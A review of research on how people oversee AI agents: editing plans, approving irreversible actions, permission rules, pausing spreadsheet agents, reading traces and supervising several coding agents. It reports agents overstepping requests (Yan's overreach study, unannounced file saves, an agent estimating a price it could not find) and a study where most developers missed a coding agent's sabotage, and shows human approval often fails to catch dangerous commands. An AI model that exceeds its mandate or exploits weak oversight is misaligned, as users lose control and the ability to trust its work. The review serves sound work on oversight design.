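Nine people in a pilot study had rated the tasks' risk. The three high-risk tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The three low-risk tasks were setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. All the high-risk tasks had a flawed plan and all the low-risk tasks had a correct one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

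He and colleagues predicted that both kinds of involvement would lead to better results and better-calibrated trust. They reasoned that editing a plan is like debugging a program, which makes people more critical, and that checking each action gives people more chances to catch mistakes. To measure calibration, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a flawed one.

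| | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality, 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
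| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly affected trust in the agent, which participants rated at the end on four scales, with averages between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5. Neither kind improved calibration. Judging by the reported spread of scores, the comparison between people who could and could not edit the plan has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the experiment would probably have detected a modest improvement. Calibrated trust in the plan differed significantly only in the alarm task, where people who could edit the plan did worse.

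Calibrated trust in the execution was also almost the same in every group, at 64 to 66 per cent. For this comparison, the researchers left out cases where a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans by a small but statistically significant amount. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers excluded four people for producing more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the agent's own plans was poor enough to count as low-quality, so all four must have been people who could edit. Overall success did not differ significantly between the groups, but the averages combine large effects in opposite directions.

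### Repairing a bad plan and spoiling a good one

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The first step of the agent's plan was to log in to the account, and the second was to make the foreign exchange transactions, with the purchase and the sale listed beneath it. Because the agent could take only one action per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

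To repair the plan, the user had to split the second step so that the sale became a separate step. About 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result. None of the other 127 did, although half of them could control every step. That half could approve or change the purchase but could not add the missing sale once execution had begun. Approving steps is a weak safeguard against omissions because the person is never asked about what is missing. Checking a summary against the retrieved passages has the same weakness.

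For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. Controlling the steps raised the success rate from around 5 per cent to more than 20 per cent, while editing the plan did not help. Most people who could have corrected the itinerary still failed to get the right result.

In the alarm task, the user wanted to wake at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, when the alarm should ring at eight in the evening. The agent correctly planned to set the alarm for all five days, cancel Thursday's and create a new one for Thursday evening. Of the people who could not edit this plan, 92 per cent got the right result, compared with 79 per cent of those who could.

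The paper does not describe the harmful edits. A user could easily delete the cancellation by mistake because it seems to undo the previous step, which would leave two alarms on Thursday. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, and some asked for an undo button. Deleting a step was sometimes right, since the television repair plan had an unnecessary last step.

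Users can improve a plan by editing it only if it has a flaw that they recognise, but they can make it worse whenever they misunderstand it. If flawed plans like the currency one were as common as correct plans like the alarm one, the gains and losses from editing would roughly cancel out.

### Why people trusted flawed plans

For the two groups that could not edit, how often people trusted each plan can be calculated from their calibration scores. The plan never changed in these groups, so anyone who scored as miscalibrated on a flawed plan must have trusted it. On average, 87 per cent of participants in these groups trusted the three flawed plans, and 87 per cent trusted the three correct ones. Their trust was therefore almost unrelated to whether the plan was good, and their calibration scores were about 50 per cent because half the plans were flawed.

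He and colleagues report that calibrated trust was strongly correlated with plan quality (0.72), and infer that people calibrate well when the plan is good. But a person who trusts every plan is automatically right about the good ones. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself was only 0.06. (The paper's abstract warns that users can "easily mistrust" agents with plausible plans, but the problem in the results is that people trusted them too readily.)

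The researchers attribute this to how convincing the plans looked. They were neatly numbered, followed a logical order and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I do not find any space for improvement". Another mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine, and would have preferred to test a plan before revising it.

The kind of flaw probably mattered too. A human assistant given the currency plan would have sold the dollars. In the credit card plan, the agent had only the card's last five digits and no step for looking up the full number, though a person might do this without being told. To catch these flaws, participants had to apply the tutorial's rules on how the agent converted steps into actions, and knowing more about banking would not have helped them much. Those who could edit the plan could reopen the tutorial at any time.

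As one remedy, He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing the plan. In the currency task, the user would see a purchase beside the second step and no sale anywhere. The user could then compare what they asked for with what the agent will do, without having to know the agent's internal rules.

The calibration measure also has a weakness. Participants predicted whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet it gave a correct result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. The trip plan counted as perfect but succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. Some people therefore lost credit for a good prediction or gained it for a bad one. This doesn't explain the trust in the currency plan, which never worked without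 editing. At least 80 per cent of the people in both groups that could not edit that plan trusted it.

Being able to edit plans made participants less confident in the plans, and being able to control steps made them less confident in the execution. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while controlling steps increased effort. Participants' doubts did not help them distinguish good plans from bad ones. The researchers did not measure sense of control, so the experiment cannot show whether involvement made participants feel more in control.

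### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

People do not want to approve everything an agent does. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

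| Task | Wish to approve | Trust | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 | 4.30 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 2.40 | 3.80 | 4.80 |

The researchers compared the tasks with a Friedman test, which ranks each person's ratings across the tasks and checks whether people's rankings agree more than expected by chance. The wish to approve varied strongly across tasks (chi-squared 34.95 with 4 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Kendall's W was 0.44, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between people's rankings) to 1 (complete agreement). Trust varied less (chi-squared 16.08, p = 0.003, W = 0.20).

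Email was the only task for which students rated their wish to approve higher than their trust in the agent. The two ratings measure different things, so this difference means little by itself, and comparing tasks is more informative. Students wanted approval significantly more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted the agent significantly less with it than with three of the others.

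OpenClaw sent the email without displaying it first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people are unhappy that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the work well. The term doesn't fit perfectly here, because the task was to have the agent draft and send the email. The students had given permission but had no chance to check the email before it was sent. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the message but still thought a person should review it first.

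The email also had the lowest success rating, so part of the fall in trust may reflect worse work. Worse work is a less convincing explanation for the wish to approve, which was nearly two points higher for the email than for any other task.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. The assignment task had the highest stakes, but people had the least desire to approve the agent's actions in it. However, the paper also classifies this task as irreversible. The agent only identified the right files and never submitted them, so the student could still check its answer. The desire to approve therefore seems to depend on whether the agent itself takes the irreversible action.

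It is sensible to want to approve an action that cannot be undone, because checking afterwards is of little use if the harm is already done. But the study cannot isolate this reason, because sending the email was also the only action that reached another person and could embarrass the student. Comparing a private deletion that cannot be undone with a message that the sender can recall would help to separate these reasons.

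The sample was small and came from one university. The students were used to chatbots but new to delegating tasks to agents. They all did the tasks in the same order, with a harmless file search first and the email second. The files were invented and the email went to a test account, so students emailing a real professor might have reacted more strongly. The students' strong wish for approval may also be partly a reaction to this version of OpenClaw, which gave no preview.

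Even reversible actions can surprise people. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a single intervention at the wrong level of autonomy sharply reduced people's trust. An agent can reduce such surprises by listing the files it has changed, without requiring approval for each one.

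### Whether approval stops unwanted actions

None of the students could approve or reject the email, so their ratings measure their wish for an approval step, not its benefit. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what people do when an agent asks for approval. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

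One group approved or rejected each of the agent's actions. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the agent could always act, could never act, or had to ask.

The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once the researchers counted the time spent setting them.

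These people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions until the agent asked them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, users had approved 133 when asked. With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, who faced 245 excessive actions between them, so about 60 per cent went through. The 20-point difference implies that around 40 per cent also went through when people approved every action separately.

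Yan treats these as failures of protection, and they would be if the user wanted the agent to keep to the original request. But some participants may have welcomed an unrequested action once they saw it. The three groups also differed in several ways, so it is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules made the rest of the process safe, or judged individual prompts differently when fewer appeared.

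People can also become less careful about approving an agent's work as they get used to a system. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a study of people who planned tasks with language models. In the observed sessions, participants checked intermediate results less in the second half as they hurried to finish. Their average trust was 3.6 out of 7 before the session and 5.5 during it, but this rise is hard to interpret because the first rating was of language models in general and the second was of this particular system.

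An agent that asks for approval less often interrupts the user less, but may have to redo more work after a mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake at step 6 of a 30-step task and every later step depends on that step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 25 steps. If the user checks every ten steps, it must redo five. If the user checks every step, it must redo only one, but the user is interrupted 30 times instead of three.

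In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for placing checkpoints to minimise the expected total time spent checking, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In an experiment with 48 people, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 per cent less time with them. This supports a few well-placed checks over one late check. The experiment did not test approval of every step, though people in the researchers' earlier interviews thought checking everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

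### From alarms to professional work

Anyone can understand the everyday tasks, so ignorance of the subject does not explain why people missed errors. Professionals would bring more knowledge and have more to lose. Participants in the plan experiment earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, and nobody was harmed if the agent failed to sell the dollars. The medical experts who steered InsightAgent, by contrast, found nearly all the relevant studies it had missed.

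Professional expertise would help people catch some flaws in a plan more than others. An analyst reading an agent's plan for her report on flood cover would probably notice if it ignored rebuilding costs. She might not notice that the plan puts two searches in one step, which will lead the agent to search only the first folder. Professional plans are also longer, and each step may contain technical details that she has to accept without checking.

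Reserving approval for irreversible actions should carry over better. An agent can easily redo a document search or a draft page, but it can't undo sending the report to an insurer, so a required check before sending would be worth the interruption.

Agents have also changed a great deal. The plan experiment appeared in 2025 but used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. Even when the plan was perfect, the agent got about a third of the results wrong. In nearly half of those cases, it failed to produce a valid action, an error that newer models probably make much less often.

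Better plans would make people look better calibrated even if their judgement stayed the same. If one plan in ten were flawed and people still trusted 87 per cent of all plans, their calibration score would rise from 50 to about 80 per cent. They would also have less to gain from editing the plans. If nine plans in ten were like the alarm plan and one like the currency plan, the success rates in the experiment imply that letting people edit would reduce correct results by about 11 percentage points. Clearer tools and an undo button could shrink that loss.

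Users now have options between approving everything and approving nothing. Yan describes how the coding agents Claude Code and Codex combine reusable rules with automatic review, and can confine an agent to a restricted part of the computer. These arrangements let people focus on fewer decisions, but someone still has to choose the rules well.

Beginners still find it hard to supervise more capable agents. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use the commercial agents Operator and Manus to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Participants generally completed these simple tasks and were impressed. But the agents produced more messages than participants could comfortably follow, and relied on people's trust before giving them any reason for it.

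## Stepping in while an agent works on spreadsheets and code

A person who delegates a spreadsheet or program to an agent has to check formulas and code, which can look correct even when a step is wrong. Some tools therefore show the agent's steps as it works and let the user change one without starting again.

The idea of stepping in while an AI works is older than today's agents. In *AI Chains* (2021), researchers split a language model's task into a series of smaller, visible steps, and people's average rating of their control rose from 4.5 to 6.2 out of 7. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat with two other tools, one that worked step by step and one that divided the analysis into larger phases. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues,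 2026) summarises this work and reports that people felt significantly more in control when they could edit steps than when they had to prompt the model again for the whole task.

### A spreadsheet agent that pauses

An agent that edits a spreadsheet writes its decisions directly into the cells, which display the results but not the formulas. If an analyst asks for the average flood claim in each region and the agent counts blank cells as zero, the averages will be too low but may still look plausible.

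Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an Excel add-in whose agent pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and can ask a question or type a correction for that step alone. If later steps depend on that step, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old branch for comparison.

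The researchers chose these pauses after watching eight people use an earlier version. Many small steps disrupted people's work, and large steps were hard to check. Five of the eight also hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict what else would change. Branching seems to have helped, since 15 of the 16 people in the main study used it.

The 16 participants were 12 graduate students and four professionals in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and a similar one with a plain agent that changed the spreadsheet immediately and then summarised its changes. Each task had five requirements, such as looking up values on another sheet.

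| Average per session | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Length of each prompt | 13 words | 28 words |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

The evidence on error detection is thin. The averages work out to 34 problems found with PISTA and 28 with the plain agent, but Sabouri and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference. The count includes problems that the software flagged. The researchers also did not plant errors, so the two agents may have made different numbers of mistakes.

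People using the plain agent reviewed its work afterwards and found almost as many problems as people using PISTA. This weakens Sabouri and colleagues' conclusion, shared by several participants, that people using PISTA caught errors they would have missed in a later review. The study offers better evidence that pauses help people understand and steer the work. People explained significantly more of what PISTA had done, felt more in control of guiding it, and corrected it with much shorter prompts. Twelve of the 16 also felt more ownership of the spreadsheet.

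### Trust that comes from watching

Sabouri and colleagues claim that participants trusted PISTA's output more because they had watched it being built, not because it was more accurate. The results support ruling out accuracy as the cause, since the spreadsheets met about the same share of requirements with either agent. The extra trust may have left people better or worse calibrated, depending on whether they trusted the plain agent too little or too much.

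The evidence for the first half comes from interviews. The questionnaire covered control, effort and understanding, but the paper lists no question on trust. Unlike the plain agent, PISTA also explained each step, let people change it and suggested questions to ask. Any of these could have raised trust without people watching the work closely. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displayed formulas and data ranges, which would have given them the most direct evidence that a step was right.

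One participant who trusted PISTA more "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. The researchers treat this as a benefit, and it could be if the participant had already checked each formula. But nearly half the requirements were unmet, so many users had good reason to keep checking. Another participant trusted PISTA more even while checking it manually. Sabouri and colleagues infer from such comments that people who checked more carefully trusted the output more, but they do not report measuring this relationship.

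There is a reasonable case for trust built step by step. If the analyst has confirmed that the agent handled blank cells correctly, she knows something about the spreadsheet that she could not learn from a finished average. To show that PISTA encourages this kind of trust, researchers would need to compare how much people trust individual steps with whether those steps were right.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

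People who do not watch an agent work can read its trace, a record of its reasoning and actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, to test traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plans, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, but the result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Requiring approval for irreversible actions did not prevent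 these errors, because estimating a price is not irreversible.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a trace. People judged whether the answer to a finished task was correct, with the full trace available beside the summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
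| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so some of the checklist's advantage may be due to errors that were easier to spot. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Still, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which suggests why a flowchart might do badly. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did".

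A PISTA participant gave much the same reason for letting that agent continue, saying its steps matched what the participant had wanted to do. Sabouri and colleagues see this resemblance as a strength, because people can easily spot departures from their own approach, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see it as a source of overreliance. Both could be right, since a familiar sequence would help the analyst notice a skipped step but could reassure her when the agent did the expected step wrongly, for example by looking up the right region in last year's table.

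For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the existing one. They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People found errors faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the existing one that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85).

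With 12 people, the study could have missed a useful gain in accuracy. But speed and confidence rose while accuracy stayed similar, which suggests that a trace should not be judged by how much people like it or how quickly they finish. The AI explanations in the data-extraction experiment also saved time, but people accepted more wrong entries.

### Supervising several agents

Developers often start another agent while they wait for the first, so they also have to decide which one needs attention. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for this with 16 developers and researchers at one company. The tool helps users divide the work, keeps a log for each agent, and has a dashboard that signals when an agent has finished, asked a question, hit an error or become stuck.

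Each person spent up to 20 minutes on one set of six programming tasks with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on another set without it. Both conditions used GitHub Copilot.

| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 0.018 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.002 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 6.2 | < 0.001 |
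| Success in redirecting agents, 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.603 |
| Perceived control, 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.414 |
| Trust in the output, 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.261 |

People felt much better at noticing when to step in, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful when they stepped in. Long and colleagues explain that a developer who knows an agent is stuck may still not know how to help it. An agent can also work steadily on the wrong solution without triggering any signal.

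Interviews suggested another reason. Without the tool, developers had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched between them, which refreshed their memory of the code. One described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Another became less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Removing tedious tracking may therefore leave people with less of the knowledge they need to intervene well.

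Participants' sense of control did not rise significantly, but 16 people are too few to rule out a modest increase. They were also supervising about one more agent at a time. Feeling as much in control of three agents as of two could count as an improvement, though the researchers did not ask about control over each agent.

The productivity gain also needs careful interpretation, because participants did not have to review the code systematically and the study did not measure how well they verified it. The researchers did check that the reported changes were in the code. When asked which condition made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

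### Expertise and understanding

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well people understood an agent's code, which Long and colleagues did not test. Ma's team observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot as an agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company.

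The data did not record which employees had left, as the instructions mentioned, so participants had to construct a substitute, such as treating employees with falling activity as likely leavers. Without intervention, the agent tended to define leavers using the same information it then used to predict them. This error, called label leakage, would make the model appear very accurate because it was mostly reproducing the agent's definition.

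The researchers rated how much of the work each person kept under their own control. People who kept more control finished less of the task (correlation −0.59) but understood it better (0.73). Experts explained their work better than novices, averaging 51 per cent on understanding against 22 per cent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with little understanding had left most of the work to the agent.

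The apparent trade-off between finishing and understanding may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers did not score people on questions about parts of the model they had not built, so those who built less answered fewer questions. The time limit also forced people to choose between finishing and understanding, which they might not have to do if they had a week. According to the abstract, people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the difference in validity between people with high and low understanding was not significant.

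Involvement also did not reliably protect people from the main error, label leakage. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this error in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it, although four of them were experts. In a later exercise without AI, 70 per cent of participants caught an error in how an analysis had selected its data. Nobody noticed that its conclusions ignored correlations close to zero, an error they could have found only by comparing the text with the numbers.

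Trust was more closely related to people's confidence than to the quality of their work. Those who had been more comfortable delegating to AI beforehand were more confident in their output (correlation 0.68), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. Before the task, seven of the 12 novices described themselves as more hands-on than they turned out to be, and none described themselves as less so, though they were describing their usual work and this task was unfamiliar. One designer who expected to lead the work sent the agent only two prompts and completed everything, but scored zero for understanding.

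### What developers approve

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These company data come from people's own work, but they do not measure whether the decisions were right. People may think harder about plans, but a user may also reject a sound plan because she has a new idea. Most individual actions are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

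Anthropic also reports an experiment that tested whether people approve requests carefully or out of habit. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

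The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks actions. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in that experiment. Still, Long and colleagues cite a separate study of over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

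People who approved every action in Yan's experiment did much better, blocking around 60 per cent of the excessive ones. One likely reason is that excessive actions were common there, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People get used to clicking "approve" after a long run of harmless requests. Everyday actions may also be easier to judge than computer commands.

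Developers let coding agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic report, described by the technology news site The Decoder, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki gives a figure of over 40 per cent for people with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that users interrupted the agent more often with experience, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent.

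Experienced users may therefore be replacing constant approval with monitoring, stepping in when something looks wrong. But part of the rise in interruptions could come from turning approvals off, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to stop it, when before they could just say no. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the tool from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have been adjusting it to suit themselves. None of these figures measures whether experienced users catch more errors.

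### The cost of approving a long run

Most stretches of unaided work are still short, but the longest are getting longer. In Claude Code, the median was about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. The longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing models that users could leave running for hours, and it said that research agents at one customer, Nuro, worked overnight. These are a company's examples rather than measurements of typical use.

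METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a person would take, not how long the model runs. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Anthropic sees the gap between such estimates and actual use as a sign that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. But at that success rate, someone would still have to find out which half of the results were wrong.

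Even short tasks produce a lot to check. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for a single user task. They also cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, at which reading all of that output would take over 13 minutes.

Suppose an agent takes one action every 15 seconds and the user needs five seconds to approve each. Forty-five minutes of agent work would require 180 approvals and 15 minutes of the user's time. Eight hours of agent work overnight would require 1,920 approvals, taking two hours and 40 minutes, and the user would have to stay awake because the agent would stop at every request. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 approval requests, a number this user would reach within 17 minutes.

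Approving every step of a long run therefore takes a lot of effort and probably gives poor protection. PISTA reduces the number of decisions by grouping minor operations and pausing for consequential changes, but the user must be present for each pause. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

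## How to design a study of oversight levels

The experiments on document summaries do not show whether an insurer's analysts should choose the passages, edit the summary or do both. A single experiment could answer that question, but its value would depend on several design choices that are easy to get wrong.

### Crossing selection with editing

Suppose 128 insurance analysts each produce four short summaries with an AI system. For each summary, the system retrieves 20 passages of about 100 words each, eight of them relevant. If nobody intervenes, it writes one sentence about each of ten passages, six of them relevant. The researchers randomly divide the analysts into four groups of 32, one for each combination of two factors with two settings each (a 2 by 2 factorial design).

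Everyone can open all 20 passages at any time, because otherwise the analysts who choose passages might also be the only ones who see them. Everyone can also flag a sentence in the summary as wrong or note that something is missing. These flags and notes don't change the summary, but they record what people notice even when they cannot correct it.

Some of the sentences are false. The table gives invented figures for the share of false sentences that each group rejects by flagging, correcting or deleting them.

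| | Cannot edit the summary | Can edit the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot choose passages | 40% | 60% |
| Can choose passages | 45% | 75% |

Choosing passages raises the share by 5 points among people who cannot edit and by 15 among people who can. Editing raises it by 20 points among people who cannot choose passages and by 30 among people who can. The main effects are the averages, 10 points for choosing passages and 25 for editing. The interaction is the extra 10 points that choosing passages adds when people can also edit. It would fit the idea that people who have just read the sources recognise errors in the text more easily.

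Many studies instead use a ladder, in which each group has the previous group's controls plus one more. Here, the groups might be no control, selection, and selection with editing, with results of 40, 45 and 75 per cent. The 35-point difference between the first and last groups does not show which control caused it. Comparing neighbouring groups suggests that editing adds 30 points, but editing alone adds only 20, and the other 10 depend on people having chosen the passages first. An insurer that kept editing but dropped selection would therefore expect a 30-point gain and get 20.

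In the headline-writing experiment, the first group could only select a headline, the second could also guide the model, and the third could also edit the result. Ding and colleagues defend this design because comparing neighbouring groups shows the effect of each addition. The comparison shows what editing adds for people who have already guided the model and selected a headline. But without a group that could only edit, the experiment cannot show what editing does by itself, or whether guiding the model still helps people who can edit.

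### Planting errors and omissions

Seeding the summaries with known errors lets the researchers count the errors that people miss. Each summary omits two relevant passages, which the system does not use by default, and contains two false sentences.

The false sentences need more care, because the summary changes with the passages each analyst chooses. The researchers could write a true and a false sentence for every relevant passage, such as "premiums may rise" and "premiums will rise", and have insurance experts confirm that the passage contradicts the false one. A program would then build each summary from the sentences for the chosen passages, using the false version for two passages picked at random. Analysts could change what the summary covered, but it would always contain two false sentences. Some analysts would see the true version of a given sentence and others the false one, so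 an unusually obvious error could not favour one group.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method. Five language models acted as overseers and judged recommendations in 19 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that met a customer's criteria. Each task had one correct recommendation and one that broke a single criterion, and the review that revealed the fault was always visible. Because the overseers were not people, the results are not evidence about how people check AI output.

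The method would still work with people, including the researchers' test of whether an overseer gave the right reason for a rejection. The reason was right for 98 per cent of the rejected errors. Without this test, an overseer that rejected nearly everything would seem good at catching errors. The analysts should likewise say what is wrong with each sentence they flag.

Seeding errors makes the task less realistic. Here a fifth of the system's sentences are false, which is probably more than in real work, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. The experiment is therefore better suited to comparing ways of working than to predicting how many errors analysts will miss in an office. A more realistic rate would require far more reading. If 2 per cent of sentences were false, each analyst would have to check 40 summaries to encounter the same eight errors. The researchers should also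 use closed cases, so that no planted error reaches a client.

### Selection that has no effect

Honeycutt and colleagues kept the quality of the output constant so that better output could not explain a rise in trust. If the researchers did the same here, the insurer would not find out whether selection improves its reports. If they let people improve the output, the insurer could find out, but the researchers could not tell whether better output caused any rise in trust.

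Adding a version in which analysts' selections have no real effect would help with both problems. Analysts in this version choose passages as usual, but the program builds the summary from another analyst's choices for the same report, a technique called yoking. Both groups read, choose and wait in the same way, and on average they receive equally good summaries. If both groups feel equally in control, the act of choosing is probably enough to produce the feeling. If the analysts whose choices count feel more in control, the feeling depends at least partly on their actual influence.

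Some analysts may notice a sentence in the summary about a passage they rejected. Others may not, because two analysts who both look for the eight relevant passages will often agree. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) discusses an extreme case, the techniques magicians use to steer a spectator towards a particular card. Spectators can still feel that they chose freely. A written summary gives people more evidence to compare with their choices than a card trick does, so the researchers should ask at the end whether the analysts thought their choices had mattered. They should not simply exclude those who doubted it, because the remaining analysts might be less observant. They must also explain the deception afterwards.

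Editing cannot have an ineffective version, because an analyst would see at once that her correction had disappeared. But the researchers could offer the ineffective selection both with and without editing, which would add two groups of 32 and bring the total to 192 analysts.

### Optional or required use

The researchers must also decide whether to require analysts to use the controls. If selection were required and editing optional, the two controls would differ in whether analysts had to use them, as well as in stage. Requiring both would remove that extra difference, but analysts who saw nothing wrong might make needless changes, as some people did when they edited a sound plan for an AI agent. Making both optional is closer to ordinary work.

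When a control such as editing is optional, researchers should compare everyone who could edit, including those who chose not to, with everyone who could not. People who choose to edit are probably more careful to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the benefit. Including non-users does dilute the measured effect. If editing improves its users' scores by 20 points and 60 per cent of those offered it use it, the average difference between the groups is only 12 points.

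### One arrangement each or all four

Each analyst could try one arrangement or all four. Trying all four removes differences between people from the comparison, so the experiment needs fewer analysts. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) had 12 image editors use two versions of a tool, with half starting on each version.

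When each person tries several oversight levels, what they learn at one can affect how they work at the next. An analyst who has chosen passages once knows that the system leaves things out, and may look for omissions in every later summary. Varying the order does not fully solve this, because selecting first could change how people edit more than editing first changes how they select. Ding and colleagues gave each person only one arrangement, but they did so to avoid fatigue and confusion.

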